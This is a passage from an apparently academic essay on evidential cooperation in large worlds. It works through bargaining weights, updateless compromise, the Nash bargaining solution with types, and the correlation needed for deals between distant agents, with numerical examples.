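Agent 2 would rather keep the original terms on day two, since they give it 4.4 instead of 2.4. But if it keeps them for that reason, its choice is poor evidence about agent 1, who has the opposite reason. Oesterheld makes this point about range normalization. If an agent accepts a rule because it already knows that the rule favours it, it learns little about those whom the rule harms. Agent 1 would make the same mistake if it asked for new weights only because it had been unlucky, since agent 2 has no such reason to change them. If each agent insists on the terms that favour it, both keep their own cake. To cooperate on day two, they need a shared reason for choosing the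 terms. For example, both could keep the weights because they settled them on day one, or both could accept the terms that give equal gains on present information, whomever those terms favour.

### Fixing the exchange rate before the game is known

Oesterheld notes that Stuart Armstrong makes a somewhat similar point with a similar game. Two people can either split a few euros or let the first have an aircraft carrier while the second gets nothing. The second person has little reason to agree to the carrier option. A standard bargaining rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of its best possible result. In this game, the first person gets a 50% chance of the carrier and the second gets a 50% chance of €3.

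Suppose instead that they choose a rule before they know which of them will get the offer. Under the standard rule, each has a one-quarter chance of the ship and a one-quarter chance of €3. If they agree that whoever gets the offer can take the ship, each has a one-half chance of it, which is better for both as long as the ship is worth more to each of them than €3.

Armstrong's argument applies to any set of possible games. Let game j have probability pⱼ, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be the utilities that the two parties get if they play it. Suppose that they fix a positive number μ in advance, and in every game choose the outcome with the highest value of aⱼ + μbⱼ. Could some other policy give both of them more in expectation? If so, it would also give a higher expected value of a + μb. But that expected value is

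Σ pⱼ(aⱼ + μbⱼ),

and they have already made each term as large as it can be. So no other policy is better for both.

Conversely, any policy that neither party can improve on in advance without harming the other maximizes the same weighted sum in every game. In the cake machine example, agents who reset their weights on day two count agent 1's utility double if the flavour is vanilla and agent 2's double if it is strawberry. Because their weights differ between the two flavours, they expect 1.8 each when they could have had 2.2.

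Economists had reached a closely related result decades earlier. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proves that a rule for choosing from a set of possible utility allocations must be utilitarian if it is linear and never passes over an outcome that everyone prefers. Linearity can be read as requiring, roughly, that people expect the same utilities whether they apply the rule before or after they learn which problem they face. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two people, the rules that meet Myerson's conditions are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

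A rule that equalizes gains separately in each game does not have this property. In cases like the cake machine, its users can either make every game fair given what they know when they play it or maximize their expected gains before they know which game they will play, but not both.

The results show that, whatever exchange rate μ the parties choose, changing it from game to game makes them worse off by the standards they had at the start, but the results do not determine what μ should be. Each party would like a value that favours its own utility, and they have to settle it by some other means. Symmetry settles it for the cake machine, but other agents may have no symmetrical starting point.

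The brothers who share a pizza also have to choose when to set the terms. CLR describes the updateless version of their agreement as variance normalization done at a hypothetical "point of precommitment", ignoring what the parties have since learned about who is better placed. To decide what to agree at that point, each brother only has to judge how much more he would enjoy a slice when hungry than when nearly full, without comparing his enjoyment to his brother's.

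CLR allows that one brother may be hungrier this evening, or may have been born with genes that make him like pizza more. If hunger comes and goes, a brother who gives up a slice tonight can expect to get one back another evening, so he may have reason to keep to the rule even when he knows he is the less hungry one. But a brother who always likes pizza less will give up slices at every dinner, and he can defend the rule only on the grounds that he might have been the other brother.

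### When the parties start with different beliefs

The calculations so far assume that both parties assign the same probabilities to the possible games. In a large universe they may not, because the cooperating agents will know different things. The theorem behind the weighted sum is also less secure when people form their own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well from the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework, which takes probabilities as given, to Savage's, in which probabilities represent each person's beliefs.

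*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) examines how differences in belief affect the weights when two players might build a machine to act for them both. To ensure that no other policy is better for both players by their own beliefs, the machine must evaluate each player's utility using that player's beliefs, and over time give more weight to whichever player's beliefs better predict what it observes.

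We can see why by changing the beliefs of the agents who share the cake machine. Suppose agent 1 is 80% confident that the machine makes vanilla, and agent 2 is 80% confident that it makes strawberry, so each expects the flavour it likes less. With equal, fixed weights, each thinks it has only a 20% chance of getting all the cake, and expects 0.2 × 4.4 = 0.88. Without a compromise, each would expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so neither would accept those weights.

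Now suppose the agents agree to multiply each agent's weight by the probability it gave to the flavour the machine makes. If the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 has four times the weight of agent 2 and gets all 2.2 units, which are worth 2.2 to it. Before the flavour is known, agent 1 therefore expects 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76, and agent 2 expects the same. The agents are in effect betting on the flavour, and each expects to gain from the bet.

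When the flavour becomes known, the weights change in a way the agents chose in advance. An updateless agent can accept weights that depend on observations in this way, but it will not reopen the agreement because it turned out to be the loser.

### Would the weights really move?

Oesterheld doubts that new information would shift the weights considerably, "once a few basic factors have been taken into account". An agent's gains from compromise depend on the decisions of cooperators throughout the universe and on how those decisions affect its values. The agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of places it cannot observe to revise its estimate of these gains by much. If it learns that the compromise harms its values locally, it still knows little about how they fare elsewhere.

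His argument works well for local facts. Suppose the two value systems face the cake machine problem in 1,000 separate places, and an independent coin toss decides the flavour in each. A supporter of agent 1's values learns that the machine near her makes vanilla. Keeping to the original weights now means a loss of 1 unit of utility here by her values, but she still expects a gain of 0.7 in each of the other 999 places. Her estimate of the total gain falls only from 700 to 698.3. If her willingness to keep to the weights is evidence that cooperators elsewhere do the same, she has reason to keep to them even if she isn't updateless.

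But suppose all the machines came from one factory and make the same flavour. She then learns from one vanilla cake that her values stand to lose 1,000 units in total. Facts about physics, or about how hard it is to satisfy a certain kind of value, could resemble the factory more than the coin tosses. Oesterheld lists unsettled questions that may affect opportunities to have an impact, including whether anyone can create new universes in a laboratory and whether fundamental physics involves suffering. He gives them as reasons to think we know little, but an answer to one of them could change the stakes in a great many places at once.

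CLR also lists differences between value systems that may be general in this way. Some values are easier to promote than others for structural reasons, and some are better known or have more supporters. CLR thinks that even people who have thought little about such differences probably have a rough idea whether an updateless compromise would favour their values. This is compatible with Oesterheld's claim if the differences are among his "basic factors", but then the claim covers only what remains after the parties have agreed on how to treat those differences.

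A rough idea of the stakes may not make either agent want new terms. Suppose the two agents with the cake machine learn only that vanilla, which would make agent 1 the loser, has become more likely. By the utilities in the table, agent 1 still expects more from the original weights than from no compromise as long as the probability of vanilla is below about 71%, and more than from weights reset on day two as long as it is below 62.5%.

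The gains stop being equal much sooner. If vanilla has a probability of 60%, agent 1 expects to gain 0.36 from the original weights and agent 2 expects 1.04. Under a strict rule of equal gains, the agents would already have to revise their compromise, even though both still gain from it. Oesterheld's claim is therefore more plausible if the weights only have to leave everyone with a worthwhile gain than if they have to keep the gains equal.

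His claim also depends on our present ignorance. If later researchers know much more about the universe, they may learn which value systems the original weights favour and by how much. Oesterheld thinks any information that would significantly shift the weights is potentially harmful, and that it is important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they learn it. For example, a discovery that made one value system much easier to promote everywhere would give people with other values a reason to ask for new weights once they heard of it.

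## How learning one's own values changes the amount of compromise

When an agent learns its own values, it finds out what it wants from a compromise and gets some evidence about how many other agents want the same thing. This evidence matters because the more cooperators share its values, the less it can gain from cooperating, and if they all share them, it has nobody to compromise with.

Agents can compromise more if they ignore what they have learned about themselves. For example, Agent 1, which has the cake machine, gives up more under the terms it would have accepted before it knew the flavour than under the terms it would accept afterwards. When agents have learned their values, the amount of compromise can vary greatly depending on whether they ignore only the evidence those values provide about other agents or ignore the values as well.

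### A model with types

Treutlein models ECL as a game among n players, each of which has a type. Each player stands for a causally separate universe with a civilization that can engage in ECL. All players share a prior p, where p(t) is the probability that a given player has type t. A player who learns that its own type is t assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any other player having type t′. This posterior is the joint probability that two players have types t and t′, divided by p(t).

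Suppose that the players adopt a compromise α, which tells each type what to do. Let α(t′, t) be the utility that a player of type t′ then produces for a player of type t. A player of type t should expect

EUₜ(α) = α(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) α(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types t′, including t itself. The first term is what the player does for its own values in its own universe, and the rest is what it expects from the other n − 1 players.

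In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two types of player, and a separate fair coin flip decides each player's type. A player can cooperate, which produces 2 units of utility for each type, or act selfishly, which produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. With one other player, a player expects 2 + 2 = 4 if both cooperate and 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 if both are selfish, so it has no reason to cooperate. With ten other players, it expects 22 if everyone cooperates and 18 if everyone is selfish.

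When n is very large, a player's own sacrifice hardly affects its expected utility. But if it cooperates, it should expect other players of its type to make the same sacrifice, and that loss doesn't become negligible. Let β be what the players would do without a compromise. A player of type t gains from the compromise if

Σ p(t′ | t) [α(t′, t) − β(t′, t)] > p(t | t) [β(t, t) − α(t, t)],

where the sum now runs only over types other than t. The left side is what it expects to gain because players of other types cooperate, and the right side is what it expects to lose because players of its own type do.

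In the example, a player gains 2 units when a player of another type cooperates and loses 1 when a player of its own type does. If p is the probability that another player shares its type, cooperation is worthwhile only if 2(1 − p) > p, which means p must be less than two-thirds. A player who learns that 70% of the others probably share its values should not cooperate, although it would have cooperated if it had expected only half of them to share its values.

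The prior affects the condition only through the posterior probabilities. A player cannot gain if it is certain that all the others share its type, and it cannot gain from type t′ if it is certain that nobody has that type. It makes no difference to the player whether a type is rare or bad at producing what the player values, because either makes the same product smaller. Treutlein shows that doubts about whether another type reasons similarly can also be treated as a lower probability for that type.

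The formula assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe, so it doesn't cover, for example, an agent who cares about average happiness across all universes. The formula also assumes that all the players start with the same prior, which Treutlein considers unrealistic. He thinks that without a common prior, the gains might be smaller or the analysis might fail altogether. He judges each compromise after the players have updated on their types because he wants to allow for players with different beliefs, but he does not argue that they should update.

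### The Nash bargaining solution

Many compromises can pass this test. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to find out which of them rational players could adopt. A dependency equilibrium is a joint set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each player's action has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. In effect, all players follow EDT and share the same beliefs about how their choices are connected. Treutlein proves that any compromise that leaves every type at least as well off as selfishness is a dependency equilibrium, so the players need some further reason to expect one compromise rather than another.

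He suggests that a simple rule with plausible axioms behind it could give them one, since similar agents might all settle on it. His main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution. The players identify a disagreement point, which is what each would get without an agreement, and choose the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. Multiplying one player's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, which doesn't change which outcome is chosen, so the rule needs no common unit of utility. It also leaves everyone better off than at the disagreement point, which variance normalization does not guarantee.

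Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's theory to people who don't know each other's types. In Treutlein's version of their solution, the players maximize

Π (xₜ − dₜ)^p(t),

the product over all types of each type's expected gain, raised to the power of its prior probability. Here xₜ is the utility that a player of type t expects with the compromise, and dₜ is what it expects without one.

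The exponents are prior probabilities so that splitting a type in two doesn't change the solution. Suppose we relabel half the players of one type, which creates two types with the same values and options. If every type had an exponent of 1, the product would include that type's gain twice, and the solution would shift in its favour although nothing important had changed. Harsanyi and Selten's axioms rule out such a shift. With prior probabilities as exponents, the two new types together have the same weight as the old one.

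The solution therefore uses a player's posterior to calculate its expected gain and the prior to set how much that gain counts. Even a player who has updated on its own values weighs the types by the probabilities it assigned before it knew which type it was.

In another of Treutlein's examples, each player has a three-quarters chance of being type 1 and a one-quarter chance of being type 2, independently of the others. Both types therefore have the same beliefs about the other players after learning their own type. Each player has one unit of resources, and a value system gets √r units of utility from r units of resources. Without a compromise, a player of type 1 expects 0.75 units of utility from each other player, and a player of type 2 expects 0.25. Under the Nash solution, these rise to about 0.92 and 0.39, and players of both types give about 15% of their resources to type 2's values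 and the rest to type 1's.

We can compare this with setting the terms by giving the types equal exponents, or by asking what a player that didn't know its type would choose to maximize its expected utility.

| Terms | Share of all resources for type 2's values | Type 1 expects | Type 2 expects | Expected before learning one's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 25% on average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
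| Nash solution, prior exponents | 15% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.788 |
| Nash solution, equal exponents | 23% | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.778 |
| Best for a player who doesn't know its type | 10% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.791 |

A player who doesn't know its type will probably turn out to be type 1, so it wants only 10% of resources to go to type 2's values. Players of type 1 therefore give away less than they would under the Nash solution, which they could accept after learning their type. Players of type 2 give away more, 90% rather than 85%. So in this example, deciding before learning one's values means more compromise for players with rare values and less for those with common ones.

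The Nash solution is not the only possible choice. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, uses other axioms to derive a different generalization. Treutlein notes that Harsanyi and Selten's two-player axioms do not directly fit his model, though he thinks the analysis should carry over.

More seriously, some players may do better by leaving others out. Treutlein gives an example with three players who each get 3 if nobody cooperates. Players 1 and 2 can help each other at little loss to themselves, and can also help player 3, who can do little for them in return. The Nash solution gives about 4.33 to each of players 1 and 2, and 5.67 to player 3. But if players 1 and 2 cooperate only with each other, they get 5 each.

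Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three players would want players 1 and 2 to help player 3 as much as they can. Players 1 and 2 would then get 4 each and player 3 would get 7, for an average of 5. If they leave player 3 out, the average is about 4.33. Players 1 and 2 lose this reason for helping player 3 when they learn which player they are.

Cooperation between two players can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 stop pursuing separate goals that also benefit player 3 and pursue a shared one instead. Their own utilities rise from 5 to 8, while player 3's falls from 15 to 5. No feasible outcome gives player 3 at least 15 and the others at least 8, so any compromise that keeps player 3 at 15 or more gives players 1 and 2 a reason to leave. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the selfish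 outcome as the disagreement point.

### How quickly the gains shrink

So far, players who learned their own types learned nothing about others' types. Treutlein also considers a case with two types, each with a prior probability of one half, in which players who know their own type think any other player shares it with probability p. If p is more than one half, players of each type think their type is more common than players of the other type think it is.

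Suppose again that returns are square-root and that each player gives a share x of its resources to the other type's values. By symmetry, the Nash solution is the x that maximizes

p√(1 − x) + (1 − p)√x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives √x / √(1 − x) = (1 − p) / p, and so

x = (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

If p is one half, each player gives away half its resources and expects 41% more utility than without a compromise. If p is three-quarters, each player gives away only a tenth and expects 5% more.

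Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term he takes from Stuart Armstrong. When players think the other type is less common, they expect fewer partners to help them. Each of those partners also gives less, because it thinks fewer players have the values it would help. For players who already think the other type is rare, halving its probability therefore cuts the gains to about a quarter.

The gains fall much more slowly if returns are logarithmic. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia". Drexler argues that when resources are vast, securing the gains from compromise matters far more than getting a larger share of them. Suppose each player has a billion units of resources, and a value system gets ln r units of utility from r units of resources. A player could then produce about 20.7 units of utility for its own values, or about 20.0 if it gave away half of its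 resources.

The best share to give away is now simply 1 − p, the probability that another player has the other type. These figures follow from Treutlein's formulas:

| Probability that another player shares one's type | Share given away, square-root returns | Gain | Share given away, logarithmic returns | Gain with a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 62.5% | 26% | 17% | 37.5% | 55% |
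| 75% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

In the logarithmic case, cooperation stops when (1 − p)r is 1 or less, because the other type's share is then too small to produce any utility. With a billion units, players stop cooperating only when they are almost certain that everyone shares their type. With 100 units, they stop once they think the other type has a probability of 1% or less.

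How much less an agent should compromise after learning its values therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. If it goes from thinking half of the others share its values to thinking three-quarters do, it should cut what it gives away by four-fifths under square-root returns, but only by half under logarithmic returns.

### Ex ante, interim and ex post efficiency

Economists distinguish three stages at which people can judge an arrangement. At the ex ante stage, nobody knows their own type. At the interim stage, each person knows their own type but not the others'. At the ex post stage, everyone knows everyone's type. An arrangement is efficient at a given stage if, given what people believe at that stage, no feasible alternative would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

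*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency. They differ in the stage at which efficiency is judged and in whether they account for incentive constraints, which matter when people could gain by lying about their types.

If we leave those constraints aside, any arrangement that is efficient ex ante is also efficient at the interim stage. If an alternative were at least as good for every type and better for one, a person who did not yet know their type would also have preferred it. But an arrangement can be efficient at the interim stage without being efficient ex ante. For example, when three-quarters of players are expected to have type 1, the Nash solution gives 15% of resources to type 2's values. We can't improve on this for one type without harming the other, but players who don't yet know their types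 expect slightly more utility if the share is 10%.

Between stages, people may also change their minds about an arrangement. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may reject a rule that is efficient even after accounting for incentive constraints. They call a rule durable if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and they show that some efficient rules are durable. Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) studies how private information and the timing of commitment together limit what people can achieve by contract.

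If every type of agent would prefer a different compromise after learning its values, correlated agents in separate universes could all switch to it, even though they can't hold a vote. A bargain that seems best before agents learn their values may therefore be one they would all abandon afterward, whatever their values turned out to be.

### Two possible worlds

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, each with the same very large number of agents. In one, 75% of agents hold value system A and 25% hold value system B. In the other, the percentages are reversed. Each agent has one unit of resources and gets square-root returns. The agents are perfectly correlated, so they all give the same share x to the value system they don't hold. What share should an agent with value system A prefer?

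If she treats herself as a random agent, her own values are evidence that she lives in the mostly-A world, which now has a probability of 75%. The proportion of others she expects to share her values is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

She therefore wants to maximize 0.625√(1 − x) + 0.375√x. The formula for square-root returns gives x = 0.375² / (0.625² + 0.375²), or about 0.26.

Now suppose she keeps her values but doesn't treat them as evidence about the worlds. At even odds, she expects half of all agents to hold A, so she maximizes 0.5√(1 − x) + 0.5√x, which gives a preferred share of 0.5.

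Finally, suppose that she doesn't know her values either and is equally likely to be any agent. Whichever world is real, she has a 75% chance of being in its majority, where she would get 0.75√(1 − x) + 0.25√x from every other agent. She has a 25% chance of being in the minority, where she would get 0.25√(1 − x) + 0.75√x. Weighted by these chances, the total is 0.625√(1 − x) + 0.375√x. This is the same expression she maximized when she knew and used everything, so her preferred share is again about 0.26.

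The number 0.625 appears again because it is the probability that two random agents from the same world share values. An agent who knows she holds A gets it by updating on her values, while an agent who doesn't know her values gets it by reasoning that they are probably common, whatever they are. They agree because the example treats A and B alike. The gain an agent expects before learning her values is the average of what A-agents and B-agents expect afterwards, and here those two expectations are equal for every x.

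The agent who prefers 0.5 combines knowledge of her values with ignorance of what they are evidence for. She judges every outcome by A, but ignores the fact that people who hold A usually live where A is common. The table shows how well A does, per agent, in each world and by each set of odds:

| Share each agent gives away | A's utility in the mostly-A world | A's utility in the mostly-B world | Expected at 75% for the mostly-A world | Expected at even odds |
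|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.729 | 0.686 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Once A-agents have updated on their values, they prefer everyone giving away 0.26 to everyone giving away 0.5, and by symmetry so do B-agents. The even split is therefore not efficient at the interim stage or ex ante, and every agent in either world would reject it. At the ex post stage, agents also know which world they are in, and they disagree. In the mostly-A world, A-agents would like everyone to give away 0.1, and B-agents would like everyone to give away 0.9. Agents do not combine the values of one type with the beliefs of someone who doesn't know her type at any of the three stages.

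But McAllister's formula for an updateless agent prescribes exactly that combination if we replace U with A's utility function and M with the agent's prior. An updateless agent with fixed values gives up a little of what A could have in the mostly-A world so that A has more in the mostly-B world.

So choosing behind a veil doesn't always require more compromise than choosing with full knowledge. If the agent ignores what her values indicate about the worlds, she goes from 0.26 to 0.5, but if she also ignores the values themselves, she returns to 0.26. An argument for choosing behind a veil therefore has to specify whether the veil hides the agent's values or only what they indicate about the worlds.

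An agent who keeps her values but ignores what they suggest about how common they are never expects them to be more common than she would if she updated on that evidence. Let f be the proportion of agents in a world who hold her values, A. Before she updates, she expects this proportion to be E[f]. If she updates as a random member of a very large population, she expects E[f²] / E[f], which is at least as large because the variance of f can't be negative. Ignoring the evidence therefore leads her to expect at least as many partners with other values, and under square-root returns she prefers at least as much compromise.

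The calculation also depends on how she treats evidence about herself. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), an online post, describes rules for moving from evidence of the form "I observe this" to beliefs about the world. The post defines a world only by its objective properties, which don't include which inhabitant is "I". In the example, both worlds contain many A-agents, so the objective fact that someone holds A doesn't favour either world. An A-agent reaches 75% only by treating herself as a random draw from the agents in her world. If she rejects that step, she keeps even odds and prefers the even split, without ignoring anything she considers evidence.

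It also matters that only one of the worlds is real. Suppose instead that both populations exist, as distant regions of the same universe, and that agents in each region can benefit the values of agents in the other. An A-agent can still conclude that she probably lives in the mostly-A region, but this doesn't change how common she thinks her values are among everyone who might help her. Half of all agents hold A wherever she lives, so she prefers to give away half whether or not she updates, and would choose the same if she didn't know her values.

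The large universe that ECL assumes may well contain regions of both kinds, but an agent can still be uncertain how common her values are across the whole universe. For example, she may not know whether evolution tends to produce A or B. Her own values are then evidence about the whole universe, as they were about the single real world in the illustration.

### Worlds with only one value system

The disagreement grows as each world becomes more uniform. If m is the proportion of agents in the majority, the probability that two agents from the same world share values is m² + (1 − m)². Under square-root returns, the preferred shares are:

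| Majority in each world | Chance that another agent shares one's values | Share preferred by an updated agent, or by one who doesn't know her values | Share preferred by an agent who keeps her values but ignores the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 26% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 4.6% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With a majority of 75%, an updated A-agent would rather give away 26% than 50%, but she still prefers the even split to no compromise. She expects 0.707 from the even split and 0.625 from no compromise. If the majority is larger than about 82%, she expects to do worse under the even split than with no compromise.

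In the limiting case, one possible world contains only A-agents and the other only B-agents. An updated A-agent knows that everyone in her world shares her values, so she gives nothing. Nobody there could give her anything in return that she wouldn't get anyway. A's utility is 1 per agent.

An updateless A-agent who keeps her values gives half her resources to B, even though no B-agent exists. Her policy gives A a utility of 0.71 in both possible worlds. A policy of giving nothing gives A a utility of 1 in the world with only A-agents and 0 in the world with only B-agents, which averages 0.5. She is trading with B-agents who would have given half their resources to A if they had existed. She is like someone who pays in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails.

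An agent who doesn't know her values gives nothing either. Whichever world is real, everyone in it will share her values, so she is certain to get a utility of 1 if nobody gives anything away, but gets only 0.71 if everyone follows the even split. She therefore agrees here with the agent who ignores nothing about herself, and only the agent who keeps her values but ignores the evidence wants to compromise.

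An agent who knows she holds values A cares how well A does even in a world where nobody holds A. An agent who doesn't know her values, and imagines being any of the inhabitants, considers only how well each inhabitant's values do in that inhabitant's own world. She therefore gives A no weight in a world of B-agents, because nobody there minds if A does badly.

Leaving those outcomes out can seem wrong. If A is the aim of reducing suffering, its supporters will not think suffering matters less in a world where nobody objects to it. They may therefore want an arrangement under which agents in that world would relieve some of it. Armstrong has compared trades like this to insurance against not existing.

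An updated agent can agree that the suffering in a world of B-agents would be terrible. But she knows that this world isn't real, so giving half her resources to B won't relieve any suffering there. She should make that sacrifice only if she should still act on odds that she now knows to be wrong.

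## Which agents count as partners once one knows that they differ

In the examples with two value systems, A-agents and B-agents always gave away the same share of their resources. Real agents' choices may be less closely correlated. Someone who knows that she holds A can act for reasons that no B-agent has, and then her choice may be evidence only about other A-agents. In that case, she has no reason to compromise with B-agents, however many there are.

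An agent therefore has to work out which other agents its choice is evidence about (its correlated agents) and whose values it should benefit as a result (its partners). The two groups need not overlap.

### Why correlated agents and partners can differ

In *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a collection of answers to common objections, Nguyen and Aldred describe a circle of three agents. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. Whom should Alice help?

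Suppose that each of them can pay $1 to give one of the others $3. Anyone who adopts a rule should think the next agent in the circle 50 percentage points more likely to adopt it, and there are no other correlations. One possible rule is to help the agent whose choice is evidence about yours, so Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. If Alice follows this rule, she pays $1 and expects an extra 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 from Bob, so she gains $0.50 on average. Bob and Charlie can reason the same way.

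Another possible rule is to help the agent about whom your choice is evidence. Alice would then help Bob, but if Bob follows the same rule, he helps Charlie, which doesn't benefit Alice. So Alice should help Charlie, as Nguyen and Aldred tentatively conclude. Charlie is her only partner, even though Bob is the only agent correlated with her.

Finnveden points out that evidence can run in only one direction when two agents have different information. If Alice already knows what Charlie has chosen, her own choice gives her no new evidence about his. Charlie may know less about Alice, in which case his choice may still be good evidence about hers.

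The groups also differ under Lukas Gloor's advice in CLR's post about the pizza. He thinks it debatable whether anyone's decisions correlate enough with those of other people on Earth. Yet he advises cooperators to benefit mainly the value systems they know well, which are often those of the people around them. Doing so gives them evidence that distant cooperators also benefit the value systems those cooperators know.

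Gloor doesn't think cooperators should try to benefit as many value systems as possible. If the compromise includes three value systems, an agent can work out fairly quickly which of them it is best placed to help, but with three hundred this takes much longer, and each value system gets a smaller share of everyone's attention. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would include them all, but for anyone else, knowing a value system well is a good reason to be the one who helps it.

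This advice suits some values better than others. A utilitarian who promotes her neighbours' values can hope that distant cooperators have utilitarian neighbours, since Gloor expects simple value systems like utilitarianism to be widely known. Someone with parochial values can hope for much less, because few agents elsewhere will have heard of what she wants.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Nguyen and Aldred quote, suggests that it is better to be nice to those who would have been nice to you if your situations had been reversed. This more familiar test of whom to help doesn't require a partner to be able to return the favour, but it excludes agents who would never have cooperated.

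### Exceptions in one's own favour

Once an agent knows that it holds values A, it may exempt itself with a rule such as "everyone should compromise except those who hold A". But B-agents can make the same exception for B, and then neither group gains anything. This is the mistake Dennis makes in the donation game, except that his rule exempts a name instead of a set of values.

Agents who differ in their values, unlike agents who differ only in name, may also differ in their circumstances. One value system may be more common than another, or easier to satisfy, so its supporters may have a reason that others lack to favour a certain rule.

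Gloor says an agent is "superrationalizing" if it thinks it is following one rule of cooperation when a different rule guides its behaviour. He imagines two value systems, Straightforwardism and Complicatedism. Most cooperators share the practical priorities of Straightforwardists, while Complicatedists care little for the projects that the majority favours.

Straightforwardists may decide that nobody needs to think hard about the compromise and that everyone can just do what obviously benefits many value systems. They do well if everybody reasons this crudely, so they are tempted to assume that everybody will. Complicatedists may worry that others will overlook them. They may then work to benefit an even more obscure value system, hoping that others will make the same effort for Complicatedism.

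Both groups choose rules for reasons that apply only to them. Someone who is careful about minorities because she belongs to one isn't following the rule "be careful about minorities whatever your position". Her choice is therefore weak evidence about what agents in the majority will choose, since they lack her reason to be careful.

Complicatedists can also make the opposite mistake. They might support a popular project that does nothing for them, reasoning that if they do their part, others will do theirs, including whoever is best placed to help Complicatedists. But if they never check whether they are well placed to help some rare value system, they have no grounds for expecting others to check. Gloor concludes that both groups should use a procedure that benefits their two value systems equally, allowing for how common and powerful each is.

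### Describing the choice more abstractly

An agent who avoids all these mistakes may still find that it differs from the others in ways that matter. Gloor lists nine kinds of asymmetry between possible cooperators, among them the following:

- For some agents, accepting ECL would mean abandoning projects in which they have already invested heavily, while others would hardly have to change their plans.
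- People whose aims often conflict with other people's may think about cooperation a great deal, and so discover ECL earlier and take it more seriously.
- In a world where all intelligent beings hold the same values, it is hard to guess what agents elsewhere might want.
- Civilizations at different stages of development may reach very different conclusions about the compromise.

Any of these differences might affect whether an agent cooperates at all, and so weaken the correlation. Gloor replies that the effect depends on how abstractly the agents describe their decision. Few agents share the choice of whether to give up one particular project for another, but all of them can ask what general method cooperators should use to choose their projects, and all have an incentive to pick the method that yields the largest gains.

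Agents who adopt the same rule can act differently. Suppose project x would benefit value systems A, B, C and D, and project y would benefit E, F, G and H. Under the rule "work on a project that your values share with others", an A-agent works on x and an E-agent works on y. The A-agent does nothing for E, but by following the rule it gains evidence that B-, C- and D-agents are following it too, and their work on x benefits A.

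This reply relies on Oesterheld's claim that a method of deciding is compatible with almost any values. The reply is easiest to accept when the rule serves the agent's own values fairly well, as in the case of projects x and y. Larger gains may be available if some agents do what they are especially good at, even when it is useless or harmful by their own values. Gloor thinks an agent must be much more confident in its reasoning before attempting such trades, because if it is wrong about the correlation, it takes a loss and gains nothing.

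Finnveden proposes a more precise version of the abstract choice. An agent considers everyone who is trying to decide what to do, and looks for a joint policy that assigns each of them an action. Every agent must expect to do better by following this policy than by simply pursuing its own values. The policy should also divide the gains fairly and be one that other agents are likely to settle on. This procedure is described without reference to anyone's particular situation, so a decision to follow it may well correlate with other agents' decisions to do so.

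What follows is less clear if agents can only approximate the procedure. They would have to guess what the others believe, and what the others believe about one another's beliefs. Finnveden also doubts whether one agent's crude attempt is good evidence that others are making sophisticated ones.

### How much correlation a deal needs

In Finnveden's account, agents need not correlate equally with everyone to reach a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are considering one. If Alice does her part, her estimate of the probability that Bob does his rises by c_AB. Her part costs her l_A and gives Bob g_B. Bob's part costs him l_B and gives Alice g_A, and doing it raises his estimate for Alice by c_BA. They both expect to gain if

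c_AB × g_A > l_A and c_BA × g_B > l_B.

For example, suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any amount he likes, and each correlation is 50 percentage points. Alice expects to gain only if cooperation requires Bob to send more than $2, and Bob expects to gain only if it requires him to send less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests about $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of $0.17.

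If at least one party can scale its contribution up or down in this way, some deal will benefit both exactly when

c_AB × c_BA × (g_A / l_A) × (g_B / l_B) > 1.

Alice's leverage is g_B / l_A, the good she does for Bob per unit of her own loss, and Bob's is g_A / l_B. Regrouping the four quantities this way doesn't change the product of the ratios. Like the Nash bargaining solution, the condition doesn't require a common unit of utility.

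Suppose that Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and Bob wants as many staples as possible, and they live in distant parts of the universe. Where Alice lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, so she can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up. Where Bob lives, both cost $6. If each correlation is only 10 percentage points, multiplying the two correlations by Alice's six staples per paperclip gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06. No deal is possible because this is less than 1.

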